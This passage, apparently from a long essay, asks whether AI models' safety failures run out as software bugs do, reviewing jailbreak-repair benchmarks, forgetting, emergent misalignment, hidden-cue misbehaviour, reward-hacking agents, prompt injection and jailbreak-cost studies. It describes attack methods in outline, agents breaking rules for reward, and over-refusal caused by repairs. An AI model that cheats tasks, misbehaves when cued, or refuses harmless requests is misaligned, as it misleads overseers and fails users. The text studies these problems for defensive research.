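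Constantin (2026) summarises Microsoft's account, the most detailed one, in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. The defect came from a July update to the servers that handle incoming traffic. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder. The defect caused no outage for more than three months, until Teams traffic moved onto the same servers while an unrelated fault had taken nearly 14 percent of their capacity out of service. Each server that failed passed its traffic to the next, and within two hours more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding.

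Microsoft has not said that the July update was a security fix, so the case is weak evidence about patching, but it is better evidence about locality. The damage spread across the world, yet engineers traced it to one piece of code and wrote an update that restored the old version. A model's developer can go back to an earlier copy of the weights, but that also undoes everything the model has learned since. Removing only a repair made in July, while keeping the training from August to November, is much harder because the repair and the later training changed the same weights.

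Kane's claim is therefore mostly right about software. Most security fixes hold, a small share fix the vulnerability only partly, and a smaller share do harm. Haste and AI-written patches could raise both shares, but the outages aren't yet evidence that they have.

### Repairing a model's refusals

Until recently, researchers tested repairs to models mainly by counting how many attacks still worked and running a general benchmark. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) instead looked at what happens close to each repaired failure. They collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public sets of jailbreaks, discarded duplicates and unclear cases, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. The models always chose the most likely token, so they produced their answers without random sampling.

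An automatic classifier narrowed the 122,512 answers to 6,380 that seemed both unsafe and responsive. Another model ranked these by harmfulness, comparing them in pairs. The researchers then read each tested model's top 200 answers and kept 50, which gave 400 verified failures. Most of the prompts (241) appear on only one model's list, while 68 appear on two or more.

For each failure, a language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen kept the original's harmful purpose but changed its form through paraphrase, translation into French or Spanish, or altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five had the same structure as the original but a harmless purpose, and five used its alarming words in a harmless question. A well-repaired model should refuse the original and its 19 harmful neighbours but still answer the ten harmless ones.

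Canesse and colleagues tested four repair methods on four of the models. All four methods steer the model's activations while it runs and leave its weights unchanged. They build on the refusal direction described earlier, and the simplest, AST, adds that direction r to the activation x on every prompt:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets how hard the method pushes towards refusal. CAST adds the same push only if the activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. AdaSteer varies the push from prompt to prompt and adds an opposing push for harmless requests. AlphaSteer calculates a push designed to vanish on harmless requests. The table gives averages over the four models. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

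| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 30.4% | 98.4% | |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |

Every method made the models refuse far more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones. Scores on the general exam often did not reflect this side effect. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.5 percent of the harmful prompts, up from 31.2 percent, but it answered only 70.8 percent of the harmless neighbours, down from 97.1 percent. Its exam score fell by just 0.07 points, so a developer who relied on the exam would have concluded that the repair had no side effects.

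Over the 50 failures for that model, CAST produced about 500 more correct refusals and about 130 more wrong ones. That is roughly one new failure for every four removed, but the ratio depends on the test's mix of two harmful prompts for each harmless one. The harmless prompts were also chosen because they were close to the failures, so ordinary users would see far fewer wrong refusals.

The damage varied widely between models, so a developer can't assume that a repair which stays local in one will stay local in another. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40.1 to 92.5 percent, while answers to harmless ones fell only from 98.6 to 94.2 percent, which shows that a fairly local repair is possible. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same method made the model refuse many harmless prompts, mostly ones that resembled a failure in structure rather than wording. On the much larger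 Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion weights, AlphaSteer had the most side effects of the four methods. With AST, the least selective method on the small models, Llama-4-Scout still answered 94.5 percent of the harmless prompts.

The measurements look sound. The classifier that scored refusals agreed with people on 92.6 percent of a sample of 202, and the averages hardly moved when a different model wrote the neighbours. A more serious limit is that Canesse and colleagues fitted each method to each model once, using a shared set of prompts, rather than applying a separate patch for each of the 50 failures whose neighbourhoods they examined. For AST the set was 100 harmless prompts with refusing and complying endings, and for the other three methods it included about 1,500 harmful prompts. Their results therefore describe one broad repair and don't show what happens when a developer adds several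 repairs, one after another.

### When developers change the weights

Fine-tuning does accumulate changes in this way, because each round starts from the weights that the last one left. Researchers have known the danger since 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. The network lost the first skill as it learned the second. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of loss in language models with 1 to 7 billion weights that went through several rounds of fine-tuning. Within that range, the larger models forgot more, possibly because they had more ability to begin with.

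How much a model forgets depends partly on how the developer trains it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared teaching a model a new task by having it imitate supplied answers with having it produce its own answers and rewarding the good ones. Both methods could reach the same skill at the new task, but models trained with rewards kept more of their old abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task.

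Model editing is the closest thing to a software patch for weights. Researchers try to find the weights that hold a particular fact and change only those. If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested 5,000 edits for such consequences and found that the editing methods of the time did not consistently change related answers. The edits were too narrow, like the kernel fixes that missed a similar module.

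Repeated edits also damage things that nobody wanted to change. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that a model edited repeatedly lost earlier edits and general skills, slowly at first and then abruptly. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that even single edits worked much less well than people had thought, because earlier tests had fed the model parts of the correct answer as it wrote. Without that help, success fell from 96.8 to 38.5 percent, and methods broke down after only 1,000 successive edits, fewer than the number of vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed in November 2026 alone.

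The most troubling side effect for safety comes from training that has nothing to do with safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Although nobody had attacked the model or shown it anything dangerous, the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. The software equivalent would be adding a new font to the photo viewer and losing some of its bounds checks as a result.

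Later models have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the loss of safety as a known effect of harmless fine-tuning, and found that trivial changes to the training set-up altered the measured loss by surprising amounts. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed models' safety training with a single unlabelled prompt. This was a deliberate attack, so we can learn little from it about how often accidents happen, but it shows how small a change can undo many earlier repairs.

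### How far developers can limit the damage

These results mostly come from training without precautions. The simplest precaution is to mix examples of the old behaviour into the new training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the data, when they fine-tuned Llama models. The models became substantially safer with little loss of ability. But with too many safety examples, they began to refuse harmless prompts that merely looked dangerous, the same side effect that PatchBench later measured.

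A developer can also restrict how the weights change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, estimated how important each weight was to the old tasks and added a penalty to the training:

penalty = sum over all weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

Training can then change unimportant weights freely but incurs a large penalty for changing important ones. Later methods restrict the model's behaviour more directly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) observed that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, so they penalised changes to the probabilities of those tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.5 to about 23 percent. With the penalty, the rate rose to only about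 3 percent, and the summaries were nearly as good.

Model editors have a similar tool, AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It removes from each edit the part that would alter how the model handles a sample of facts it should keep, which corresponds to A · B being zero in the formula. AlphaEdit improved the results of existing editing methods by more than a third on average.

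These precautions protect only the prompts the developer thought to include. In the two-weight model, a developer could require the poisoning request's score to rise to 1.2 while the parent's question stays at 0.72. The only weights that do both are −1.2 and 2.4. The model then handles both prompts correctly, but the score of a request for a cake recipe, which rates 0 for dangerous words and 1 for instructions, jumps from 0.4 to 2.4, so the model refuses it. A large model has far more weights than a developer has test prompts, so it can usually pass the tests with smaller changes. Those changes may still make it mishandle prompts unlike the ones in the sample.

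Regression tests have the same limit. Developers can run thousands of saved prompts after each round of training and reject a version that does worse, which catches large losses like those from unguarded fine-tuning. But if a repair breaks one harmless prompt in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. The photo viewer's developer also has a limited number of tests, and Microsoft's load tests missed the July defect. But the photo viewer's developer can first read the new line and see which files it affects, while a model's developer has little besides the tests.

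The difference in how well repairs stay local favours the evidence that model failures persist, and does so more clearly than the size of the input space. Flaws in OpenBSD's old code became scarcer as developers made repairs that seldom did harm. Repairs to models more often change nearby behaviour, and later training can undo them, so a falling count of failures in one version is weaker evidence about the next. This difference matters less if only dangerous answers count as failures, because wrongly refusing a question about cleaning products then doesn't add to the total. It would matter even less if developers could make hundreds of repairs in succession and then show that the behaviour around every earlier repair was still intact. Canesse and colleagues name interference between repairs as a central problem for future work.

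## Can training remove failures that nobody has found?

Training a model to fix one failure can also fix others that nobody has found, because repairs spill over to overlapping prompts. In the two-weight model described earlier, training on one poisoning request raised both weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose another user asks for the same thing in milder words, which rate 0.9 on both counts. Nobody has tested this request, but its score rises from 0.72 to 1.08, so the model now refuses it. The same change raised the score of the parent's question about cleaning products from 0.72 to 1.08, so the model wrongly refuses that too.

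A patch usually removes one flaw, together with every input that triggers it, and leaves the program's other flaws alone. Adding the width check to the photo viewer did not fix the mistake in the code that reads colours. If training on a few failures regularly removes others that nobody has found, developers could reduce a model's failures faster than anyone could find them. That possibility is the best reason to think that failures are easier to eliminate in models than in software.

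### Is training a model like securing a computer?

In March 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had argued on a podcast that it would almost certainly end humanity. He also recommends a "security mindset", which means looking for every way an AI could fail, as a security engineer does with a computer system. Pope, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent, saw no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which problems in AI are hard.

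Part of the argument is that trained models tolerate changes that would break an engineered system. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a model does little harm, but a computer won't start if its hard drive and processor are swapped. Researchers can fine-tune a model separately for several tasks, add all the resulting weight changes to the original model, and get one that is good at every task. Larger models also tend to be more robust. Pope adds that developers' ability to instil a behaviour grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples they have of it, and that human writing contains many examples of people acting on human values.

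The other part concerns opponents. Suppose a defence stops 99 of 100 new methods of attack. Attackers will switch to the method that still works, and soon the defence will stop almost nothing they send. But if a training method gives a model good values 99 percent of the time, the training algorithm won't adapt to defeat it. Pope thinks such a method would be very close to a full solution. Pope accepts that users do attack finished models, and that ChatGPT at the time quickly failed against a clever user. But people aren't perfectly robust either, since enough pain or hunger could make anyone behave badly. Pope thinks it matters more whether a system steers towards or away from situations that would make it behave badly.

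Critics replied that training can go wrong without being hostile, because it finds whatever earns a high score, including cheating. Pope proposes not rewarding bad actions, but admits this is difficult when the rewards come from a learned function that nobody fully understands. This remedy also covers only the actions that come up in training, and a model may discover others in use. Pope agrees that a model that acquired bad goals would itself be an opponent, but says this possibility doesn't make today's training a contest against one.

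Pope's distinction helps forecast whether failures will run out. An incomplete repair that spreads widely can greatly reduce the failures that ordinary users meet, but attackers will target the failures it missed. How widely repairs spread is an empirical question, and most of the good experiments on it came after the essay.

### One example of each attack

An early test, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), put a filter in front of a chatbot and left the chatbot's own weights unchanged. The researchers took six ways of jailbreaking a model and gave the defenders as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per method, keeping the technique but changing the harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned the filter, a classifier that blocks suspicious input, on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

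They tested the filter on new requests that used the same six methods, and then on requests that used altered versions of them. For example, one method hides a request in a code. The defenders saw requests written in a simple letter-shifting cipher or in the numbers computers use for characters, while the altered version used Morse code. Another method leads the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns, and the altered version also disguised the text of each turn.

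Averaged over three chatbots, the filter cut the success of the familiar methods by 99.6 percent and of the altered ones by 93.6 percent. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that had worked before, about 4 familiar ones and 64 altered ones would still get through. Peng and colleagues also tried a defence closer to a software patch, in which a language model wrote text patterns for blocking attacks. With one example of each method, the patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but their effect weakened much more on altered attacks than the trained filter's did. This suggests that the filter had learned something about the attacks beyond their wording.

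However, the altered attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to defeat the new filter after seeing how it behaved. A determined attacker would, as Pope's 99 percent example assumes. The filter blocked hardly any more harmless prompts than before, but the harmless prompts in the test came from an ordinary collection of chatbot conversations. Such a collection would seldom include harmless prompts that resemble the failures, and PatchBench later found most of the damage in prompts written to do so.

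### Does safe behaviour carry over to new tasks?

Training can also carry over when developers change the model itself. Microsoft's red team found that English safety training worked in three other languages. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built hundreds of tasks for agents, which are models that use software tools. An agent could complete each task honestly but would score higher by breaking a rule. In one type of task, the agent can finish more jobs by calling an outside service more often than the user has authorised.

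Shen trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. One received a score for the work it completed. The other received the same score minus a penalty of 1 if it broke any rule along the way. Such a penalty makes honesty the best strategy if:

penalty > best score with cheating − best score without cheating

For example, if cheating can score 0.9 and honest work at most 0.6, the penalty lowers the score for cheating to −0.1. The agent saw no demonstrations of honest work and had to find honest strategies itself.

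The important test used 32 tasks of a kind that neither copy had seen. Training had covered limits on resources, but in these tasks the evidence and approvals that the agent needed changed as it worked. Both copies completed all of the work, but the copy trained only on task scores finished safely 53.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for the copy trained with the penalty. The penalty, which needed only a yes-or-no signal, therefore prevented about three-quarters of the unsafe runs on problems that it had never covered.

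Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher that worked safely or one that ignored safety. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe one considerably less well than the other. This happened with a simulated drone and with a language model, Llama 3.2, that handled customer records.

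Their explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the details of a task in a more complicated way. If a drone is flying across an open field and its destination moves a metre to the left, the shortest route barely changes. But if a forbidden zone is in the way, the same small move can switch the best safe route from one side of the zone to the other. An agent that learned from a few destinations can therefore guess the shortest route to a new destination more easily than the safe route.

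Slutzky and colleagues measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the right answer for a given small change in the task:

Lipschitz constant = largest value of (difference between right answers ÷ difference between tasks)

A high constant usually means that a learner needs more examples. For a standard family of control problems, there is a proof that the constant can be arbitrarily higher when the controller must also withstand disturbances. The proof covers simple linear systems and doesn't give a rate for language models, but it shows why better training methods may not remove the gap.

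These results are more compatible than the titles suggest. Shen's agents kept all of their ability on the new tasks but only part of their safety, since they still broke a rule in about one run in nine. Safety training removes failures in tasks nobody tested, but developers should expect safety to carry over less completely than the skills that let the agent attempt those tasks.

### Bad behaviour spreads too

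The best-known case of training that changes behaviour far beyond the training examples is a harmful one. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study that summarises their work, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

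In two control experiments, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a class. The code alone therefore couldn't explain the change. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the original examples was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who were at OpenAI and could examine GPT-4o's internals, studied how this works in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training it on bad code. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

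They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features, 2.1 million in this case, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad training, and tested each one by adding it to the activations of the normal model or subtracting it from those of a misaligned one. Ten stood out, and the one with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made normal GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

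The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write sabotaged code, so training can easily fit the examples by strengthening the villain. But villains also give bad medical advice, so the model learns to do that too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models with public weights (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of answers. The team searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories of villains and domination.

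Many failures in this case share an internal cause, and fixing one can also fix others. By contrast, correcting a few errors in a browser's image reader could not fix the security of its password store. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and trained it on about 120 pieces of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered them to 0.5 percent.

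These figures make the reversal look more complete than it was. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal even after five times as much training. Retraining on health advice mostly suppressed the spread of misbehaviour beyond code, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on good code did.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could push the models into misbehaving and back again repeatedly. The original effect was also sensitive to minor details of the data. These findings don't overturn the OpenAI result, which used different models and data, but they show that a fast recovery in one experiment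 is weak evidence of a permanent repair.

Rewarding a model for ordinary work can cause harmful behavior to spread, even without deliberately bad examples. In Shen's study, only a quarter of the tasks in one training run made cheating profitable. After 128 updates, the agent broke the rules for profit in 97.9 percent of its runs on a task of that kind. It also broke rules on some tasks where the original model had broken none in the recorded runs. A later penalty removed only part of the cheating.

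### Repairs that depend on the setting

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic version. They let models learn to cheat on programming tasks, in a training process like the one Anthropic uses for its products, and found that the models then misbehaved in other ways too. Anthropic afterwards applied safety training with chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the bad behaviour disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70 percent of the effect remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

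The repair carried over to chats outside the training data, but much less to a different kind of work. Anyone who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the repair had removed the failure everywhere.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with three popular remedies: mixing good training examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn a bad character from it. The researchers asked each model a standard set of questions, then asked them again with a cue from the bad examples. The table also includes the insecure code that users requested for a class, which had seemed harmless in the original study.

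| Training | Model | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must be a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% when the answer must be a Python string |
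| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |

The cue could also trigger bad answers on other subjects. A model that had learned to put poison in fish recipes also gave bad advice about making money when the question mentioned the maritime industry. With inoculation prompting, the cues were even harder to guess. In one experiment, the model was trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and telling it never to do so could bring the bad behaviour back.

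The third row is more encouraging than its place in that list implies. With the same cue, a model trained on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent helpful chat misbehaved 25 percent of the time, while one trained on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones did so 0.41 percent of the time. Training on the good examples last therefore seems to have removed most of the hidden behaviour as well as the visible behaviour. Inoculation also looks better under conditions closer to Anthropic's, where the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's study, and that the company has begun to use it in training Claude.

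Researchers trained all of these models on data they had deliberately made bad, so we can't infer from the rates how often commercial models contain such cues. But the results do show that a developer could easily overestimate how widely a repair works, because developers tend to test prompts similar to the ones they used for the repair, and the repair works best on those. A model that learns to conceal its behaviour from testers would be a further problem, but all of these results can occur without concealment.

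Looking inside the model as well as at its answers may help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. Developers could use this kind of signal as a warning of failures they have not yet seen. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for when they chose the feature, and they call their case relatively easy.

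### How software removes a whole class of flaws

Software developers also have ways to remove flaws that nobody has found. For example, the parameterised query described earlier stops even SQL injection attacks that nobody has invented yet. David C says that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010. After years of data theft, the makers of programming tools adopted safer defaults, and websites now rarely have the flaw.

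Memory errors, such as the buffer overflow, are a larger class. In the older languages C and C++, programmers have to prevent them themselves. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, built-in checks stop nearly all of them, wherever they would have occurred. Google began writing new parts of its Android phone system in Rust several years ago, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes the results.

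Memory errors fell from more than 70 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 percent in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share didn't shrink only because other flaws became more common. Google's C and C++ code has historically contained about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the company had found one, which it fixed before release. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language can't fully check.

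Rust helps mainly by keeping new code from adding more flaws like those in old C++ code. It doesn't repair the old code, but with fewer new flaws arriving, searching and patching can gradually use up the existing ones. This is some of the best evidence that flaws can run out. Programmers can also identify which code Rust's checks cover, including the 4 percent where the checks are weaker. Nobody can mark the limits of the repair that 120 examples made to GPT-4o in this way.

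David C argues that prompt injection has no fix like the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection. Parameterised queries work because a database engine executes instructions and stores data, while a language model has no such distinction for a fix to enforce.

David C compares the model to what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends limiting what a successful trick can achieve. One simple rule is that when a model reads something from a stranger, it should lose any powers the stranger doesn't have. A model that reads email from the public would then have no access to the company's private files, whatever instructions the email contained.

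This rule resembles a class-level fix because it limits every injection, known or unknown. But ordinary code enforces it, and the model is as easy to fool as before. The rule also makes the system less useful, since many people want an assistant that can read their email and act on their files. He suggests that companies that can't accept either the restriction or the remaining risk consider not using a language model for the job.

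The argument covers only the design of current models and one class of failure, prompt injection. Training might still make prompt injection very rare, and David C says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent it. The argument also doesn't apply when a model gives bad medical advice to an honest user, because nobody has hidden an instruction in the input. For failures like that, training may generalize beyond its examples and achieve much of what fixing a whole class of bugs does in software, but without guaranteeing that the whole class is gone.

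### When a repair does more good than harm

A simple rule combines the two kinds of spread. Suppose that each repair removes the failure it was meant for and g others, and creates r new ones. If developers make n repairs a year, then:

change in pool per year = n × (r − 1 − g)

The pool shrinks only if 1 + g is greater than r. The table shows 100 repairs a year in three invented cases.

| Case | g | r | Change in pool |
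|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that stay local | 0 | 0.05 | 95 fewer |
| Training with mostly helpful spread | 4 | 1 | 400 fewer |
| Training with mostly harmful spread | 1 | 3 | 100 more |

Repairs can therefore improve a model more than they improve software, even though they have worse side effects in models, as long as they also remove enough unknown failures. In the PatchBench example, the repair removed about four failures for every one it created, though that ratio depends on the test's mix of prompts.

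The value of g will also change as repairs continue. Suppose a model has 1,000 failures, of which 900 fall into ten groups that each share a cause and 100 are unrelated. Each repair creates two new, unrelated failures. The first ten repairs could remove all ten groups and reduce the total to 120. After that, each repair removes one failure and adds two, so the total rises. Early success with the large groups would be a poor guide to the effect of later repairs. Developers would do better to stop at that point or find a way to make repairs that creates fewer new failures.

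These counts are useful for seeing how the two effects compete, but they don't suit real models well. There is no agreed unit of failure, and almost any prompt has some small chance of producing a bad answer. Training mostly changes those chances. The count also gives a wrongly refused question about cleaning products the same weight as instructions for poisoning someone. A better measure adds up over all prompts:

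expected harm = sum of (how often people send the prompt × chance of failure × harm if it fails)

A repair is worth making if it lowers this total, which depends on who is sending the prompts. Suppose the model trained on fish recipes gives bad answers to 5 percent of questions that mention the sea and to no others, and one question in 1,000 mentions the sea. Ordinary users will get a bad answer once in 20,000 questions. Someone who has discovered the pattern can mention the sea in every question and get a bad answer once in 20 from the same model.

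Through training, developers can lower the chance of failure on many common prompts at once without finding each failure first, which is more than a patch usually achieves. For ordinary users, this favours the evidence that software bugs run out. The advantage is weaker for agents doing unfamiliar work and weakest against attackers, because the failures most likely to survive training are those least like the training examples. Against attackers, the evidence that bugs persist remains the better guide. The success of memory-safe languages does little to change that, because it depends on checks that nobody knows how to build into a model's weights.

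## Have models become harder to break as their failures were fixed?

Training can fix failures nobody has found and can also create new ones, so reasoning about repairs can't show whether models' failures are running out. A more direct test is whether people now have to work harder to find the next serious failure.

The pool equation suggests what to measure. People find flaws at a pace equal to the discovery rate times the pool, so the average wait for the next one is:

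time to next failure = 1 / (discovery rate × pool)

If each flaw has a discovery rate of 0.5 a year, a team finds one about every 4 days when 200 remain and about every 37 days when 20 remain. If the team, its tools and its hours stay the same, a wait ten times as long means that either a tenth of the flaws remain or each one is ten times harder to find. In both cases, an attacker has to work longer to find a flaw. A fair test of models would therefore give equally skilled people the same tools and goal, and record the hours or dollars they spend on each new version.

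Many testers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden requests in some subject, such as biological weapons. This is a better goal than a single failing prompt, which anyone can reword into thousands of others. Attackers can reuse a universal jailbreak, and it is closer to what software developers count as one flaw.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

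Developers often report how many attacks on a fixed list still work. Suppose a model has 1,000 weaknesses and the published attacks exploit 50 of them. Repairing those 50 cuts the success rate on the list from 100 percent to zero but removes only 5 percent of the model's weaknesses, so an attacker looking for new ones would find them almost as easily as before.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how misleading such scores can be. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their inventors' own tests. They attacked each one with methods that learn from every failed attempt, including automated search and a contest with more than 500 people. Over 90 percent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two of the defences make the user's instructions more prominent,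 and each had let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks. A program that adapted its attacks got past both more than 95 percent of the time, and the contestants produced 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

Three of the 12 defences relied on training a model on known attacks in the hope that it would learn to resist unknown ones. They failed, which makes the result of Peng and colleagues less encouraging. Their filter stopped most altered attacks, but nobody in that test was trying to defeat it.

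Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that took. They would still have counted a defence as broken if it had lengthened an attack from a minute to a week. Their results are good evidence that a score near zero on a fixed list is a poor measure of the pool, but they don't show whether models have become harder to break.

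Scores on a fixed list can also change when nobody has repaired anything. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and the attack the same and changed only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompts gave the model a personality trait, such as conscientiousness, and did not mention safety. In one case the attack's success rate rose from 2 to 58 percent. In another, the rate was 54 percent with no added personality and as low as 2 percent with one. For 18 of 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. The seven models were small and several were years old, so the effect may be weaker in current products. Still, a company that rewrites its system prompt between versions could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a repair.

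### Hours and dollars

The best-known figures on the effort needed to break a model come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute, a government body, has its own experts attack the safeguards of leading AI systems. It found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

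The expert attacked the first system by finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the second system required a new attack. Part of the 40-fold increase in time therefore came from having to discover an attack instead of looking one up, and a developer can cause that just by blocking published attacks. So more than a fortieth of the weaknesses could have remained, even though the formula above gives that fraction for a wait 40 times as long. The institute also doesn't name the systems, and if they came from different companies, the figures don't measure one company's progress.

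Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, failures don't disappear just because models get better, and someone has to work on removing them.

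When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request about cyberattacks that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biology, so the drop to six does not show that models have become easier to break. The institute had previously found other subjects much easier to attack than biology, so six hours for cyberattacks may well be an improvement.

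A test by the nonprofit FAR.AI comes closer to holding effort constant. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tried the same 1,000 random combinations and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester on four leading models. Combinations that did well on a small sample of harmful requests went on to a full set of 72 in each subject. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the full set. The cost estimates in the table are for random search, and the lower limit for the two strongest systems comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

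| System, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

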